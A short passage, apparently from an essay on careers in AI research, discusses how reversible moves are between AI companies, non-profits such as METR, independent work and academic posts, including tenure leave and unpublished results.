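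Moves between companies and non-profits are probably the easiest to reverse, because both kinds of employer rely on references from the same people. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies. Independent work is easy to start, but moving from it to a job is hard unless the researcher has collaborated with people whose recommendations employers trust.

For a professor, the decision depends largely on whether the university grants leave. Krueger can go back to Montreal if his campaign runs out of money, but a professor who resigns a tenured post may never get another. A researcher who later leaves a company can take the skills but usually not the unpublished results, so the next hiring committee may not see a few years of good work.
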